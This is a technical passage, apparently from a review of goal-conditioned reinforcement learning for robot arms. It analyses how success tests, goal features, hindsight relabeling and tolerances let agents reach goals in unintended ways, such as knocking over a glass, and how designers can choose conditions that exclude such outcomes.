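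The sparse reward is different because it stops rising at success. Suppose an arm has 10 units of effort to divide between precision x and care for nearby objects y. If the reward is x, the best division is x = 10 and y = 0, which agrees with the theorem. If the reward is 0 for any x of at least 6 and −1 otherwise, then (6, 4), (8, 2) and (10, 0) all earn 0. Raising x above 6 gains nothing, so the theorem does not apply, and the agent may take care of the nearby objects or ignore them.

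But the return over a whole episode also depends on speed. If each unit of care takes one extra step, (6, 4) scores four points lower than (6, 0), and the best policy takes no care. The trade in the proof applies again, with speed as the rewarded attribute, and the agent gives up care for speed until it succeeds as fast as it physically can. The same happens with reliability if care makes failure slightly more likely.

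So an omitted feature is at risk when protecting it would slow the agent down or reduce its chance of success, as with a glass directly between the arm and the box. An agent that maximizes its return has no reason to touch a glass at the far end of the table. The theorem's conclusion is therefore too strong for sparse goals in general, but it may well hold for the features that most obstruct the task.

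### Which cases a better projection would fix

The projection m takes a single state, so if two episodes end in exactly the same state, m returns the same value for both, whichever features it keeps. Even with a full-state goal, an episode in which the arm pushed the box properly would count the same as one in which the box popped out of the table, if both ended with the box at rest in the same place and the arm in the same position.

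A designer can therefore look at the final state alone and ask whether the user would object to it. If so, some feature of that state is wrong, and a better projection could check it. If not, the problem is in the path or the simulator.

| Case | Source | Left free | Could more goal features reject it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushed, not grasped | Andrychowicz and colleagues | how the box travels | No, the final state can be identical |
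| Block thrown through the target | calculation above | velocity | Yes, by requiring the block to be still |
| Table moved | *Specification Gaming Examples* | table position | Yes, by checking the table |
| Box ejected from the table | Andrychowicz and colleagues | contact forces on the way | No, this needs a penalty or a better simulator |
| Humanoid falls at the target | Wang and colleagues | posture | Yes, by requiring it to stand |
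| Humanoid climbs the wall | Wang and colleagues | route | No, it may stand normally afterwards |
| Lego block turned over | DeepMind | rotation, position relative to the other block | Yes, by checking either |

The division is not absolute, because a path can leave traces in the state. If the humanoid knocks the wall down while climbing it, the wall's position shows this. A designer can also create a trace by adding a record to the state, such as the deepest overlap so far in the episode, and using it as a goal feature. This lets m detect a fault in the path, but only if the designer anticipated that fault.

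### Why free features can be useful

FetchSlide would be impossible if its goal required the gripper to be holding the puck, because the target is out of the arm's reach. In FetchPush, the learned mixture of pushing and rolling works because the goal doesn't specify the box's rotation. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue more broadly for simple success tests, because detailed rewards require the designer to know what acceptable behaviour looks like, and sometimes nobody knows this beforehand.

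Robotics researchers also value some behaviour that looks like cheating in a pick-and-place task. They use the term extrinsic dexterity for a robot's use of walls, tables or gravity to do what its fingers cannot do alone. For example, a flat box may be too wide for a gripper to grasp from above. The robot can push it against the wall of a bin until it tips up, then grip it by its thin side. A goal that required the box to stay flat throughout, or a penalty for touching the wall, would rule this out.

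Moving other objects can also be part of a good solution. *Learning Synergies between Pushing and Grasping* (2018) presents a robot that learned by trial and error to combine the two. In one demonstration, three blocks lie side by side and are together too wide for the gripper, so the robot pushes them apart, then picks them up one at a time. A goal that required the neighbouring blocks to stay in place would have ruled out this method. But if the other two objects were wine glasses, the same push would be an unwanted disturbance.

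## How hindsight relabeling trains on the same omissions

Hindsight relabeling uses the projection m to compute its substitute goals, so they leave out the same features as the requested goals. If m returns only an object's position, a relabeled episode counts as a success at moving the object to wherever it ended up, even if the arm broke something on the way or never touched the object.

### When the arm never touches the object

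The earlier task was to move a block 20 cm, from (0, 0, 0) to (20, 0, 0), with a tolerance of 5 cm. This time the untrained arm spends its four steps moving through the air.

| Step | Gripper after the step | Block after the step | Reward for the requested goal (20, 0, 0) | Reward for the relabeled goal (0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 10, 20) | (0, 0, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | (5, 15, 20) | (0, 0, 0) | −1 | 0 |
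| 3 | (5, 20, 25) | (0, 0, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | (−5, 20, 30) | (0, 0, 0) | −1 | 0 |

The achieved goal is the same in every state, so the "final" and "future" rules both return (0, 0, 0), and every action earns 0. Manela and Biess (2019) point out in *Bias-Reduced Hindsight Experience Replay with Virtual Goal Prioritization* that this happens often in FetchPush.

The relabeled copies are accurate, because a block already at its goal stays there if the arm doesn't touch it. But they contain no information about how to move the block. Vulin, Christen and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Improved Learning of Robot Manipulation Tasks via Tactile Intrinsic Motivation* that relabeling has no effect on training until the object moves.

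Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, think such episodes do harm. When the block is at its goal, the arm should avoid it, but for any other goal the arm has to touch it. A network trained mostly on the first situation may learn to predict a reward of 0 in the second as well. Manela and Biess found signs of this in their own tasks, where agents trained on unfiltered data generally predicted higher returns than agents trained on filtered data, even though they performed worse.

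Contact alone doesn't solve the problem. If the arm nudges the block 3 cm, all the block's positions are within 5 cm of each other, so every relabeled transition still earns 0.

### How much of the training data this affects

If each original goal gets four relabeled ones and the object stays where it was in a share u of episodes, then relabeled copies from those episodes make up 4u/5 of the replay buffer (the agent's store of transitions), and their reward is always 0. For u = 90%, that is 72% of the buffer. Another 18% is the original transitions from the same episodes, nearly all with a reward of −1. Only 10% comes from episodes in which the object moved.

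Many relabeled goals are trivial even in those episodes. Suppose the block jumps 20 cm on the 25th of 50 actions and then lies still. Every later transition is relabeled with the block's final position, where the block already is. Earlier transitions are sometimes relabeled with its starting position, where it still is. Under the "future" rule, about 64% of the relabeled copies start with their goal already met. The copies that show how to reach an unmet goal then make up only about 3% of the whole buffer.

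A figure of 90% is plausible early in training. In many of the domains that Chuck and colleagues studied, objects interact in only 0.01% to 0.5% of states, which is an average of 0.01 to 0.5 interactions per 100-step episode. At the lower rate, at least 99% of episodes would have no interactions, and the trivial copies would fill at least 79% of the buffer. At the higher rate, those minimums would be 50% and 40%. These shares are estimated from interaction rates, not measured, and should fall as the agent learns to reach the object.

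### When an accident counts as a success

Now suppose a glass stands near the block. The requested goal is still (20, 0, 0), but the arm swings sideways.

| Step | What happens | Block after the step | Reward for (20, 0, 0) | Reward for the relabeled goal (0, 18, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The arm starts to swing | (0, 0, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | The arm knocks the glass off the table | (0, 0, 0) | −1 | −1 |
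| 3 | The arm hits the block | (0, 9, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | The block slides to a stop | (0, 18, 0) | −1 | 0 |

The relabeled episode has an undiscounted return of −3. Suppose that in another episode the arm goes around the glass and pushes the block to the same place in six steps, for a return of −5. The agent has two examples of reaching (0, 18, 0), and the one with the broken glass has the higher return. If the glass is back in its place when a user later asks for that position, the swing is the highest-return method in the data.

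To explain why relabeling is useful, Andrychowicz and colleagues describe a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player can learn from it. This reasoning is sound for the puck's path, but if the player's stick also hit a teammate, the shot would be a bad example wherever the net stood.

Some algorithms rely even more heavily on the omitted features not mattering. In *GCHR*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a policy partly by drawing it towards the actions it would take for other goals reached in the same episode. They justify this by assuming that an agent can move between any two states that satisfy the same goal, and that all these states are about equally good starting points for other goals. These assumptions are reasonable for their example of a robot at one location facing different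 ways. They fail if a heavy pan has fallen on the block, because the block's position is the same with or without the pan, but the arm may no longer be able to move the block.

### When a lucky action looks reliable

Plappert and colleagues describe a third problem, in which one action takes the agent to a random state and ends the episode. Relabeling then makes that state the goal, so the action always appears to have been a perfect choice.

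*Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a similar action, a random jump that freezes the agent where it lands. Suppose there are 100 equally likely landing places, the requested goals are spread evenly over them, and an episode lasts 50 steps. A jump on the first step reaches the requested goal 1% of the time, so its expected return is −49.5. Walking to the goal takes 15 steps and returns −14.

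After 100 jumps, we can expect one original transition with a particular goal g and one jump that landed on g, which adds four relabeled copies with the same goal. All four copies succeed, while the original has a 1% chance of succeeding. On average, 4.01 of the five transitions succeed, so the jump appears to reach g 80% of the time. Its estimated return is about −9.9, which is better than walking, so the agent learns to jump. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* reports that relabeling leads an agent to choose such an action every time.

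An object-only projection creates the same risk on a real table. A hard hit may send a block almost anywhere, but relabeling counts each hit as a success at reaching the place where the block stopped. The agent may therefore overrate hard hits compared with slow pushes that it can control.

One remedy is importance sampling, which weights each transition to correct for how often it appears in the data. In the example, each successful jump would have to count 1/401 as much as a failed one. Plappert and colleagues worried that such weights would make training too noisy, though they had not seen the bias cause trouble in practice. *USHER* (2022) later derived an unbiased weighting, which gave higher success rates in a range of random environments.

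*Unbiased Methods* shows that relabeling is unbiased in deterministic environments, where an action in a given state always has the same result. Manela and Biess describe the untouched box in FetchPush as a source of bias, but the two claims may be compatible. Each relabeled transition correctly records what the action did, so an ideal learner with unlimited data would get the right values. A neural network with limited data can still learn poorly if most of its examples are trivial. *USHER* leaves the question of bias with limited data to future work.

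### Filters for relabeled data

Manela and Biess's algorithm checks each new goal before storing the copy and skips the copy if the state at the start of the transition already satisfies the goal. They tested this filter on three simulated tasks in which the agent must pick up a ball and throw it at a target. With ordinary relabeling, the success rate stayed near zero in all three. The filter raised it in every task, and choosing more instructive goals raised it further.

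They also measured the divergence between the distribution of relabeled goals and one built around the goals they wanted the agent to learn. This divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical. The filter reduced it from 2.03 to 0.34 in the simplest task and from 5.06 to 0.96 when the ball had to clear a wall.

They did not test the filter on the Fetch tasks, where it might have a drawback. Fetch episodes continue after success, so the agent also has to learn to leave a block alone once it is in place. The filter removes relabeled examples of this, although the original transitions can still supply some.

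Checking whether the goal is already met also doesn't work well if the object moves on its own. In Chuck and colleagues' air hockey task, the puck slides towards the agent's end of the table. When the paddle misses, the puck still reaches a new position, and relabeling counts the miss as a success for that position.

Vulin and colleagues use touch instead. Their simulated gripper has force sensors, and once the total force in an episode passes a threshold (10 newtons for pushing and pick-and-place, 3 for sliding), every later step becomes ten times as likely to be chosen as a source of new goals. If contact comes halfway through, the algorithm samples that episode 5.5 times as often as one without contact. If 10% of episodes are like this, they supply about 38% of the samples.

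They combined this with an extra reward for touching the object. On the original Fetch tasks, the agent reached about the same success rate as with ordinary relabeling, but sooner, and on harder versions with more widely spread targets, it did much better. They had to place the sensors carefully because otherwise the arm could collect the touch reward by pressing on the table.

Chuck and colleagues test whether the agent influenced the target object. They train a model to predict an object's next movement with and without another object present. If a block's actual movement is much less likely under the model when the gripper is removed, they infer that the gripper affected the block. The algorithm then looks for a chain of such effects from the agent's actions to the target object. It relabels an episode only if it finds a chain, and it takes the new goal from a moment when the chain has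 reached the target.

This filter cut the number of training steps by up to a factor of four in tests that included block pushing, air hockey and a simulated kitchen. The model misjudged about 5% of cases in block pushing and 11% in air hockey, on test data in which half the cases were interactions. For the same number of steps, training took longer with the learned filter than with ordinary relabeling, at 21 hours instead of 15 for block pushing and 62 instead of 23 for a task with colliding two-dimensional shapes.

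The three filters treat the same episodes differently:

| Episode | Skip goals already met | Favour steps after contact | Require influence on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm never touches a resting block | skipped | kept, low weight | skipped |
| Puck slides past the paddle | mostly kept | kept, low weight | skipped |
| Arm nudges the block 3 cm | skipped | higher weight if the force is sufficient | usually kept |
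| Arm breaks the glass, then hits the block | kept until the block is in place | higher weight if the force is sufficient | kept |

None of them rejects an episode in which the glass breaks, because they select for movement or contact without checking whether the contact is acceptable. The influence filter can even accept an episode in which the arm hits the glass and the glass hits the block, because it allows the arm to affect the block through other objects. One version of the task with colliding shapes has two movable obstacles, but the reward depends only on the target object, so an agent that scatters the obstacles can get the same score as one that leaves them alone.

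A filter can also make accidents more common in the data. Suppose the arm touches the block in 10 of 100 episodes and breaks the glass in 6 of those 10. Without a filter, 6% of the relabeled episodes show the block moving and the glass breaking. If the filter removes the 90 episodes without contact, that share rises to 60%. The agent then learns faster from the 10 useful episodes, though the glass breaks in 6 of them with or without the filter.

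### Whether relabeling changes what counts as success

Relabeling applies the designer's success test to more goals but doesn't change the test. If the user had requested (0, 18, 0) before the arm swung, the environment would have given the same rewards of −1, −1, −1 and 0, because the test already allowed the broken glass. With relabeling, episodes that would rarely have counted as successes become common in the training data. In a random environment, relabeling also distorts the estimated chance of success.

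The fix therefore has to change the projection or the reward. If m also returned the glass's height, relabeling would turn the swing into an example of reaching "block at (0, 18, 0), glass on the floor". If the goal had the block in the same place but the glass still on the table, the swing's last step would get a reward of −1 instead of 0. A penalty for breaking the glass would also work if the program computes it from the recorded state, because relabeling changes only the goal. With a penalty of 5, the swing's return falls from −3 to −8, and the careful push, at −5, becomes the better example.

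## Choosing the goal features by hand

A success test can reject the broken glass only if the designer thought of the glass before training. It is therefore easier to choose goal features by starting from end states than from a list of everything the robot can measure. The designer can work in five steps:

1. Write down end states that the user would accept and end states that the user would reject.
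2. For each rejected state, find a feature whose value separates it from all the accepted ones.
3. Keep the smallest set of features that together exclude every rejected state.
4. Set the units and a tolerance for each feature.
5. Decide when the test applies: at any step, at the last step, or for several steps running.

The set should be small because extra features make the goal harder to reach and slower to learn.

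### A cube on a shelf beside a glass

Suppose a user asks a robot arm to put a cube on a shelf beside a glass. The cube is 5 cm wide, and the glass is 6 cm wide and 12 cm tall. When the cube is exactly on target, the gap between them is 4.5 cm. The designer lists two accepted and six rejected end states, then records the values of six candidate features for each.

| End state | User's verdict | Cube off target | Cube speed | Fingers | Gripper to cube | Glass moved | Glass tilt |
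|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube in place, arm withdrawn | accept | 0 cm | 0 | open | 30 cm | 0 cm | 0° |
| Cube slightly off, glass nudged, arm withdrawn | accept | 1.5 cm | 0 | closed | 20 cm | 0.5 cm | 0° |
| Cube still on the table below | reject | 40 cm | 0 | open | 30 cm | 0 cm | 0° |
| Cube sliding across the target | reject | 1 cm | 30 cm/s | open | 25 cm | 0 cm | 0° |
| Cube in place, fingers gripping it | reject | 0 cm | 0 | closed | 0 cm | 0 cm | 0° |
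| Cube in place, open fingers around it | reject | 0 cm | 0 | open | 0 cm | 0 cm | 0° |
| Cube in place, glass pushed aside | reject | 0 cm | 0 | open | 30 cm | 8 cm | 0° |
| Cube in place, glass knocked over | reject | 0 cm | 0 | open | 30 cm | 9.5 cm | 90° |

If the goal contains only the cube's position, as in the Fetch tasks, the test rejects the cube on the table and accepts the other five bad states. The designer can then add conditions one at a time:

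- Object at rest: the cube's speed must be close to zero. This excludes the sliding cube, which may be on the floor a second later.
- Gripper released: the gripper must be at least 10 cm from the cube. This excludes the gripped cube and the cube with open fingers around it, which the arm could still drag along when it leaves.
- Glass unmoved: the centre of the glass must be close to where it started. This excludes the glass that the arm pushed aside and the one it knocked over.

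The opening of the fingers is not a reliable check for release here, because the arm may close its fingers after withdrawing, which is acceptable, and a state where they are open around the cube should be rejected. The tilt of the glass is a valid feature but adds nothing to the glass's position, because the centre of a glass this tall drops from 6 cm to 3 cm when it lies on its side. Of the 64 possible combinations of the six candidates, the smallest that excludes every rejected state has four features: the cube's position, its speed, the gripper's distance and the position of the glass.

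The program should compute the target once, from the glass's starting position, and keep it fixed in the room. If the target moved with the glass, the arm could succeed by sliding the glass next to the cube, as it could with a movable table.

Sometimes no feature separates a rejected state from an accepted one. For example, a user may object to pushing a cube, even though the cube ends up in the same place either way. The designer then has to change something other than the projection.

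The list will also be incomplete, so it helps to watch a trained agent and add features that rule out what it does wrong. In *Towards Practical Multi-Object Manipulation using Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Jabri and colleagues (2019) trained a Fetch arm to build towers, rewarding it for each block within 5 cm of its target. The arm learned to hold the top two blocks in its gripper instead of putting them down, so the researchers added a reward term to make the hand move away from a finished tower. The printed formula subtracts this term when the hand is more than 10 cm away, which would punish the intended behaviour, so the sign is probably a misprint.

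### Units and tolerances

The two lists of end states also limit the tolerances. A tolerance has to be larger than any error in an accepted state and smaller than the errors it is meant to rule out. The tolerance can be anything between 0.5 and 8 cm for the glass, and between 1.5 and 40 cm for the cube's position.

The geometry narrows the range further. With the 5 cm tolerance of the Fetch tasks, the cube could "succeed" in a place where it overlaps the glass. With 2 cm for the cube and 1 cm for the glass, at least 1.5 cm of the gap remains. A cube turned by 45° reaches about 1 cm further to each side, which still leaves almost half a centimetre. The full test, in centimetres and centimetres per second, is then:

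f = [cube offset ≤ 2] × [cube speed ≤ 1] × [gripper distance ≥ 10] × [glass shift ≤ 1]

The product is 1 only if all four conditions hold.

On a real robot, measurement error limits how low the speed threshold can be. Suppose a camera locates the cube to within 0.1 cm and the program computes speed from two positions 0.04 seconds apart. The difference between the positions can be wrong by up to 0.2 cm, so the speed can be wrong by up to 5 cm/s. A cube lying still would then often fail the speed condition. If the program compares positions a full second apart, the error shrinks to at most 0.2 cm/s.

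Units matter most when a formula adds errors of different kinds. If a robot is 2 m from its target and one of its joints is 0.5 radians off, the squared errors are 4 and 0.25, so the sum depends almost entirely on the distance. *A tale of two goals* (Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud, 2026) describes this problem in HIRO, an earlier method in which one policy sets full-state goals for another. HIRO's reward depends mainly on the robot's horizontal position, and the agent often learns to reach that position while ignoring the joint angles, although they are part of the goal. Dividing each error by its tolerance removes the units, and the test can then require every result to be at most 1.

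### Checking every feature or averaging over them

The test for the shelf requires every condition to hold. The alternative is to combine all the errors into one number and compare that with a threshold. As with the fingertips in HandReach, averaging can hide a large error in one feature, and the size of the error it can hide grows with the number of features.

Suppose an object is off by 0.4 in one coordinate and exactly right in all the others. The squared error is 0.16, which averages to 0.053 over 3 features and 0.006 over 28. With a threshold of 0.01, equivalent to an error of 0.1 in every coordinate, the object fails with 3 features and passes with 28. In general, with n features and a threshold T on the mean squared error, a single feature can be off by up to √(nT) if the others are exact. For n = 28 and T = 0.01, that is 0.53.

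Euclidean distance counts an error in a single feature in full, but small errors across several features add up. The table compares three tests, with the computed value in brackets.

| Test | 3 features, one off by 0.4 | 28 features, one off by 0.4 | 28 features, each off by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error at most 0.1 | fails (0.4) | fails (0.4) | passes (0.05) |
| Mean squared error at most 0.01 | fails (0.053) | passes (0.006) | passes (0.0025) |
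| Straight-line distance at most 0.1 | fails (0.4) | fails (0.4) | fails (0.26) |

Only the conjunction, in the first row, treats a feature the same way however many others there are.

A goal that requires several conditions at once is harder to learn from, however, because the agent gets no credit for satisfying only some of them. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, measured this with a simulated Fetch arm that stacked blocks and also learned from 100 human demonstrations. They compared a reward given only when all the blocks were within 5 cm of their targets with a reward given for each block in place. With four blocks, the agent succeeded 1% of the time with the all-or-nothing reward and 91% with the reward per block. When some training episodes started from states in the demonstrations, the success rates were 54%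 and 73%. Each method had only two training runs, but the 90-point difference is probably too large to be chance.

The reward per block also has a weakness. Placing another block risks knocking over the ones already in the tower, so an agent may get more reward by stopping early. Nair and colleagues saw their agent do this, stacking one block and then pausing, when they removed the part of their method that imitates the demonstrations.

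They counted an episode as a success only if all the blocks were in place, whichever reward they used for training. It seems sensible to use whatever reward helps the agent learn, as long as the final test still requires every block to be in place.

The *panda-gym* paper (Gallouédec, Cazin and colleagues, 2021), which presents a set of simulated tasks for another robot arm, adds a practical argument for conjunctions. If a task involves both moving and rotating a cube, a distance-based reward needs a weight for each, which someone has to tune. With a sparse reward, the program only has to check whether the task is complete.

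### Relabeling only part of a goal

Conditions such as "at rest" need care with hindsight relabeling. If m returns the cube's speed as well as its position, relabeling may produce goals that no user will ever request, such as the cube passing a certain point at 30 cm/s.

The designer can avoid this by keeping the speed limit constant and relabeling only the position. A state with a sliding cube then satisfies no goal. This breaks the assumption that every state satisfies some goal, but the only consequence is that some relabeled copies never receive a reward of 0. The same approach works for the glass if its target is always its starting position. The reward then stays at −1 after the arm knocks the glass over, wherever the cube ends up.

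Lanier, McAleer and Baldi (2019), in *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Criteria Hindsight Experience Replay*, developed a related form of partial relabeling to learn block stacking from less data. Their algorithm decides at random, separately for each block, whether to replace its target, so a relabeled copy can combine a new target for one block with the requested target for another. A designer who wants to protect the glass would have to exclude its target from replacement.

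### Rotation, symmetry and keypoints

Rotation is awkward to compare because angles of 359° and 1° are only 2° apart, but the numbers differ by 358. Quaternions, which describe a rotation with four numbers, avoid this jump, but every rotation has two quaternions, one the negative of the other. With either representation, position and rotation errors are also in different units.

Keypoints solve these problems. They are fixed points on the object, such as its corners, and the goal gives a target position for each. TriFinger RL datasets' *Tasks* describes two tasks for a three-fingered robot and a 6.5 cm wide cube. In the Push task, the goal is the position of the cube's centre. In the Lift task, the cube must also have the right rotation, so the goal consists of the positions of its eight corners.

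The number of keypoints determines which rotations matter:

- One point at the centre fixes only the position.
- Two points on an axis, such as the ends of a pen, fix the position and direction but leave the spin about that axis free.
- Three points that are not in a line fix the full rotation.

If the object looks the same in several rotations, the test can compare its keypoints with the target in each of those rotations and use the best match. A pencil without a tip can match with its ends either way round, and a blank cube has 24 rotations to try. The TriFinger cube has a different colour on each side, so its corners are not interchangeable.

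Keypoint distances also depend on the object's size. Turning the TriFinger cube 22° about the vertical axis moves its corners 1.8 cm, whereas tilting a 20 cm bottle 22° moves its ends 3.8 cm. A tolerance of 2 cm per keypoint therefore allows less rotation for the bottle than for the cube, which is probably what the user wants, because tilt matters more for a tall object.

Averaging over keypoints still hides errors, and the TriFinger code provides a worked example. According to TriFinger RL datasets' *Source code for trifinger_rl_datasets.sim_env*, the success test for Lift is a conjunction: the cube has to be within 2 cm of its target position and within 22° of its target rotation. The distance-based reward uses the keypoints instead. Each corner contributes

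k(d) = 4 / (e^(30d) + 2 + e^(−30d))

where d is its distance from its target in metres, and the reward is the average over the eight corners. A perfect match earns 1. Now compare two end states. A cube in exactly the right place but turned by 30° fails the test and earns 0.88. A cube 1.9 cm to one side and turned by 21° passes and earns 0.87. An agent that maximizes this reward would slightly prefer the failure, although the best state under the reward is also a success.

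### When the test applies

The same conditions can give different results depending on when the program checks them. The table shows four possible eight-step episodes, using only the cube's position.

| What happens | Steps in tolerance | Any step | Last step | Any three in a row | Last three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm carries the cube past the target | 3 | success | failure | failure | failure |
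| Cube slides onto the target at the end | 8 | success | success | failure | failure |
| Arm puts the cube down, then knocks it away | 3–5 | success | failure | success | failure |
| Arm puts the cube down and leaves it | 5–8 | success | success | success | success |

A user who wants the cube to stay on the shelf needs the rule in the last column. Testing at any step suits tasks where passing through the goal is enough, such as a car reaching a checkpoint.

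Requiring an object to stay near its target for several decisions can replace a condition on speed, because a fast object would leave the target region. A puck in FetchSlide, for example, has to be slow to stay there. If a cube has to be within 2 cm of its target for 25 decisions in a row, about a second at the Fetch rate, its average speed in a straight line is at most about 4 cm/s. A designer who can't measure speed reliably may prefer this test. But the cube can also pass it while still in the gripper, because an arm can hold a cube still for a long time.

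In a final evaluation, a program can easily count consecutive steps. Counting them during training is harder because the success test takes only one state. The designer would have to add a counter to the state, and the relabeling algorithm would have to recompute that counter for every new goal.

Training also depends on whether the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal. The agent should arrive as fast as possible if the episode ends there, and arrive and stay if it continues. Serris and colleagues show how this changes the agent's speed at the goal, even when the goal specifies only a position. They gave policies a series of intermediate goals, one at a time. In a maze where reaching a goal ended the episode, a ball reached each intermediate goal at high speed and then bounced off the walls. In a task where a cart balances a pole and the episode continues, the cart slowed down before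 every intermediate goal, as if it had to stop there. Both behaviors made the agents take longer. The ball took 510 steps on average to reach the end of the maze, compared with 335 for a policy that was also given the goal after the current one.

### Success tests in published robot tasks

Several collections of simulated tasks use success tests that go beyond the Fetch goals. In ManiSkill's task of moving a cube to a point, the cube must be within 2.5 cm of the point and the robot must be static, with a joint velocity below 0.2 (*Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube*). For ManiSkill's stacking task, Hao Su Lab requires the red cube to be stably on top of the green one and not grasped. When the task is to stand a peg upright, ManiSkill checks the peg's angle and height. *Learning by Playing* (2018) uses contact instead of position, and counts a block as stacked if it touches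 only other objects, not the robot or the ground.

| Task | Source | Conditions for success | What they exclude | Still free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, slide, pick and place | Gallouédec and colleagues | object within 5 cm | object in the wrong place | rotation, speed, gripper |
| TriFinger Lift | TriFinger RL datasets | within 2 cm and 22° | cube in place but turned the wrong way | speed, fingers |
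| Pick cube | ManiSkill | within 2.5 cm, robot static | arm swinging the cube through the target | rotation, whether the arm holds the cube |
| Stack cube | Hao Su Lab | stable on the other cube, not grasped | cube held in place above the other | where the stack stands |
| Peg upright | ManiSkill | angle within 0.08 rad, height within 5 mm | peg upright but held in the air | place on the table, spin, which end is up |
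| Stack two objects | *Learning by Playing* | touches only other objects | block in the gripper or on the ground | exact position on the lower object |
| Tower of blocks | Nair and colleagues | every block within 5 cm at the last step | tower with a block missing | whether the gripper has let go |

The ManiSkill condition requires the robot to be static, but not the cube. If the arm pushes the cube and then stops, the cube can slide through the target while the robot is static. When the arm grips the cube firmly, a static robot usually means the cube is nearly still too. ManiSkill places some targets up to 30 cm above the table, where the arm has to keep holding the cube, so the test could not also require the arm to release it. Each new condition has to be compatible with the others for every goal the agent may receive.

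Contact is an efficient choice for stacking because one condition excludes both a held block and a fallen one. In the shelf task, the condition "the cube touches the shelf and nothing else" would exclude a cube that is gripped or leaning against the glass. It would still accept a cube surrounded by open fingers that don't touch it. Checking the condition also requires a simulator or sensors that detect contact.

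A designer can include a condition in the reward but leave it out of the success test. Li et al. and Lanier et al., who used the Fetch arm to build block towers, both changed the reward so that the arm would move its gripper away from a finished tower. But they counted success by the positions of the blocks alone. An arm still holding the top block at the last step would pass, so their success rates don't measure how often the tower would stand on its own.

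Only one of the tests in the table covers an object that should stay where it is. In Nair and colleagues' towers, the bottom block starts at its target, and the episode fails if the arm pushes it more than 5 cm away. The condition for the glass on the shelf works the same way, with a smaller tolerance.

### When reaching one goal blocks the next

A long task often consists of several goals in a row. To put the cube on the shelf, the arm may have to bring its gripper to the cube, then lift the cube, then move it over the shelf. If the first goal specifies only the gripper's position, the arm can reach it with closed fingers and then can't pick up the cube. This is an example of the chaining problem, in which an end state satisfies one goal but makes the next harder or impossible to reach.

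Chenu, Serris and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Sequentiality in Reinforcement Learning from a Single Demonstration*, give the example of a simulated car that drives at constant speed and can only turn gradually. Its state is (x, y, θ), where θ is the direction it faces, and its goals are positions (x, y). If the car reaches a goal close to a wall while facing the wall, it crashes before it can turn towards the next goal. They divide the goal set into valid states, from which the agent can still reach the next goal, and invalid ones.

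The designer could add θ to every intermediate goal, but then someone has to work out the right direction for each. Chenu and colleagues leave the projection alone and change what the agent gets credit for. Their algorithm, DCIL-II, takes a series of goals from one demonstration and tells the policy which goal in the series it is pursuing. The agent receives 1 for each goal it reaches, and the episode continues to the next goal. The value of reaching a goal in state s′ is therefore

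1 + γV(s′, next goal)

where V is the expected return from pursuing the rest of the series. Suppose γ is 0.9 and one more goal remains. If the car arrives facing the wall and can't reach that goal, the value is 1. If it arrives facing down the corridor and needs five more steps, the value is 1 + 0.9 × 0.9⁴, or about 1.59. The agent learns to arrive facing the right way, although no goal mentions direction. If the episode ended at the first goal, both arrivals would be worth 1.

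DCIL-II learned faster than three reduced versions of itself in the car's maze and in a task where a robot arm puts an object on a shelf. In the shelf task, the state has 604 numbers and each goal has six, the positions of the gripper and the object. The algorithm also taught a simulated two-legged robot, Cassie, to walk 15 m by following 19 target positions for its pelvis, after about 707,000 training steps. Cassie moved its feet quite differently from the demonstration, but this did no harm because the feet only had to be where the robot could take its next step.

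The method is limited to a single fixed series of goals, and it has to restart training episodes from states in the demonstration, which is difficult with a real robot. Serris and colleagues removed the first limitation by giving the policy two goals at a time, the current one and the next. In their experiments, an expert planner supplied the intermediate goals. They compared this policy with one given only the current goal, using 50 training runs for each.

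| Task | Success rate with the current goal only | Success rate with the next two goals |
|---|---|---|
| Car in a hallway | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Ball in a maze | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Cart balancing a pole | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Humanoid walking | 0.00 | 0.46 |

The humanoid given one goal took too wide a step towards its first target and lost its balance. Giving it the next goal as well helped, but it still failed more than half the time. With three goals, the success rate fell to 0.18, and with the current and final goals it was 0. Serris and colleagues suggest that the agent doesn't learn accurate values for distant goals.

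The results also show that a designer can ignore the chaining problem in some tasks. The ball and the cart reached nearly all their goals with either policy, although they were slower when the policy was given only the current goal. Serris and colleagues make the same point about the four-legged robot in Ant Maze, which is stable enough to walk on from almost any posture. To check a task, the designer can list the end states again and ask whether the next goal is reachable from each.

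### Changing the goals or the actions instead

The designer can also exclude a bad outcome without adding a goal feature. One way is to choose different goals for training, as with the targets in the air that made pushing useless. Another is to prevent the actions that lead to the outcome.

The choice of goals can make a task much harder to learn. When Nair and colleagues placed all pick-and-place targets in the air and never started an episode with the block in the gripper, relabeling alone failed completely, and they needed demonstrations to solve the task. Li and colleagues started with easier goals. Their arm first moved a single block to targets on the table and in the air, then handled two blocks, then built towers of increasing height. It eventually stacked six blocks in 75% of episodes, while the same network failed when training started with six.

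Limiting the actions is often simpler. Gallouédec and colleagues keep the gripper closed for pushing and sliding, as in the Fetch tasks, so the designer doesn't need a condition for release.

A speed limit can also replace a condition on velocity. In the original version of the maze that Serris and colleagues used, the ball's speed was at most 5 m/s in each direction, and it could turn sharply even at full speed. They made the task harder by raising the limit to 10 m/s, which forced the ball to slow down before sharp turns. A designer who wants an easier task can lower the limit until the speed at each goal no longer matters.

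The designer could stop the gripper from entering the space around the glass on the shelf. This would protect the glass from the gripper, but the cube in its fingers could still hit the glass unless the forbidden space is large enough to keep the cube away too. If the space is too large, the arm can't put the cube down beside the glass. The restriction also prevents useful movements through that space, such as reaching behind the glass to steady it. A penalty for moving the glass would still allow those movements.

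## What it costs to put the whole state in the goal

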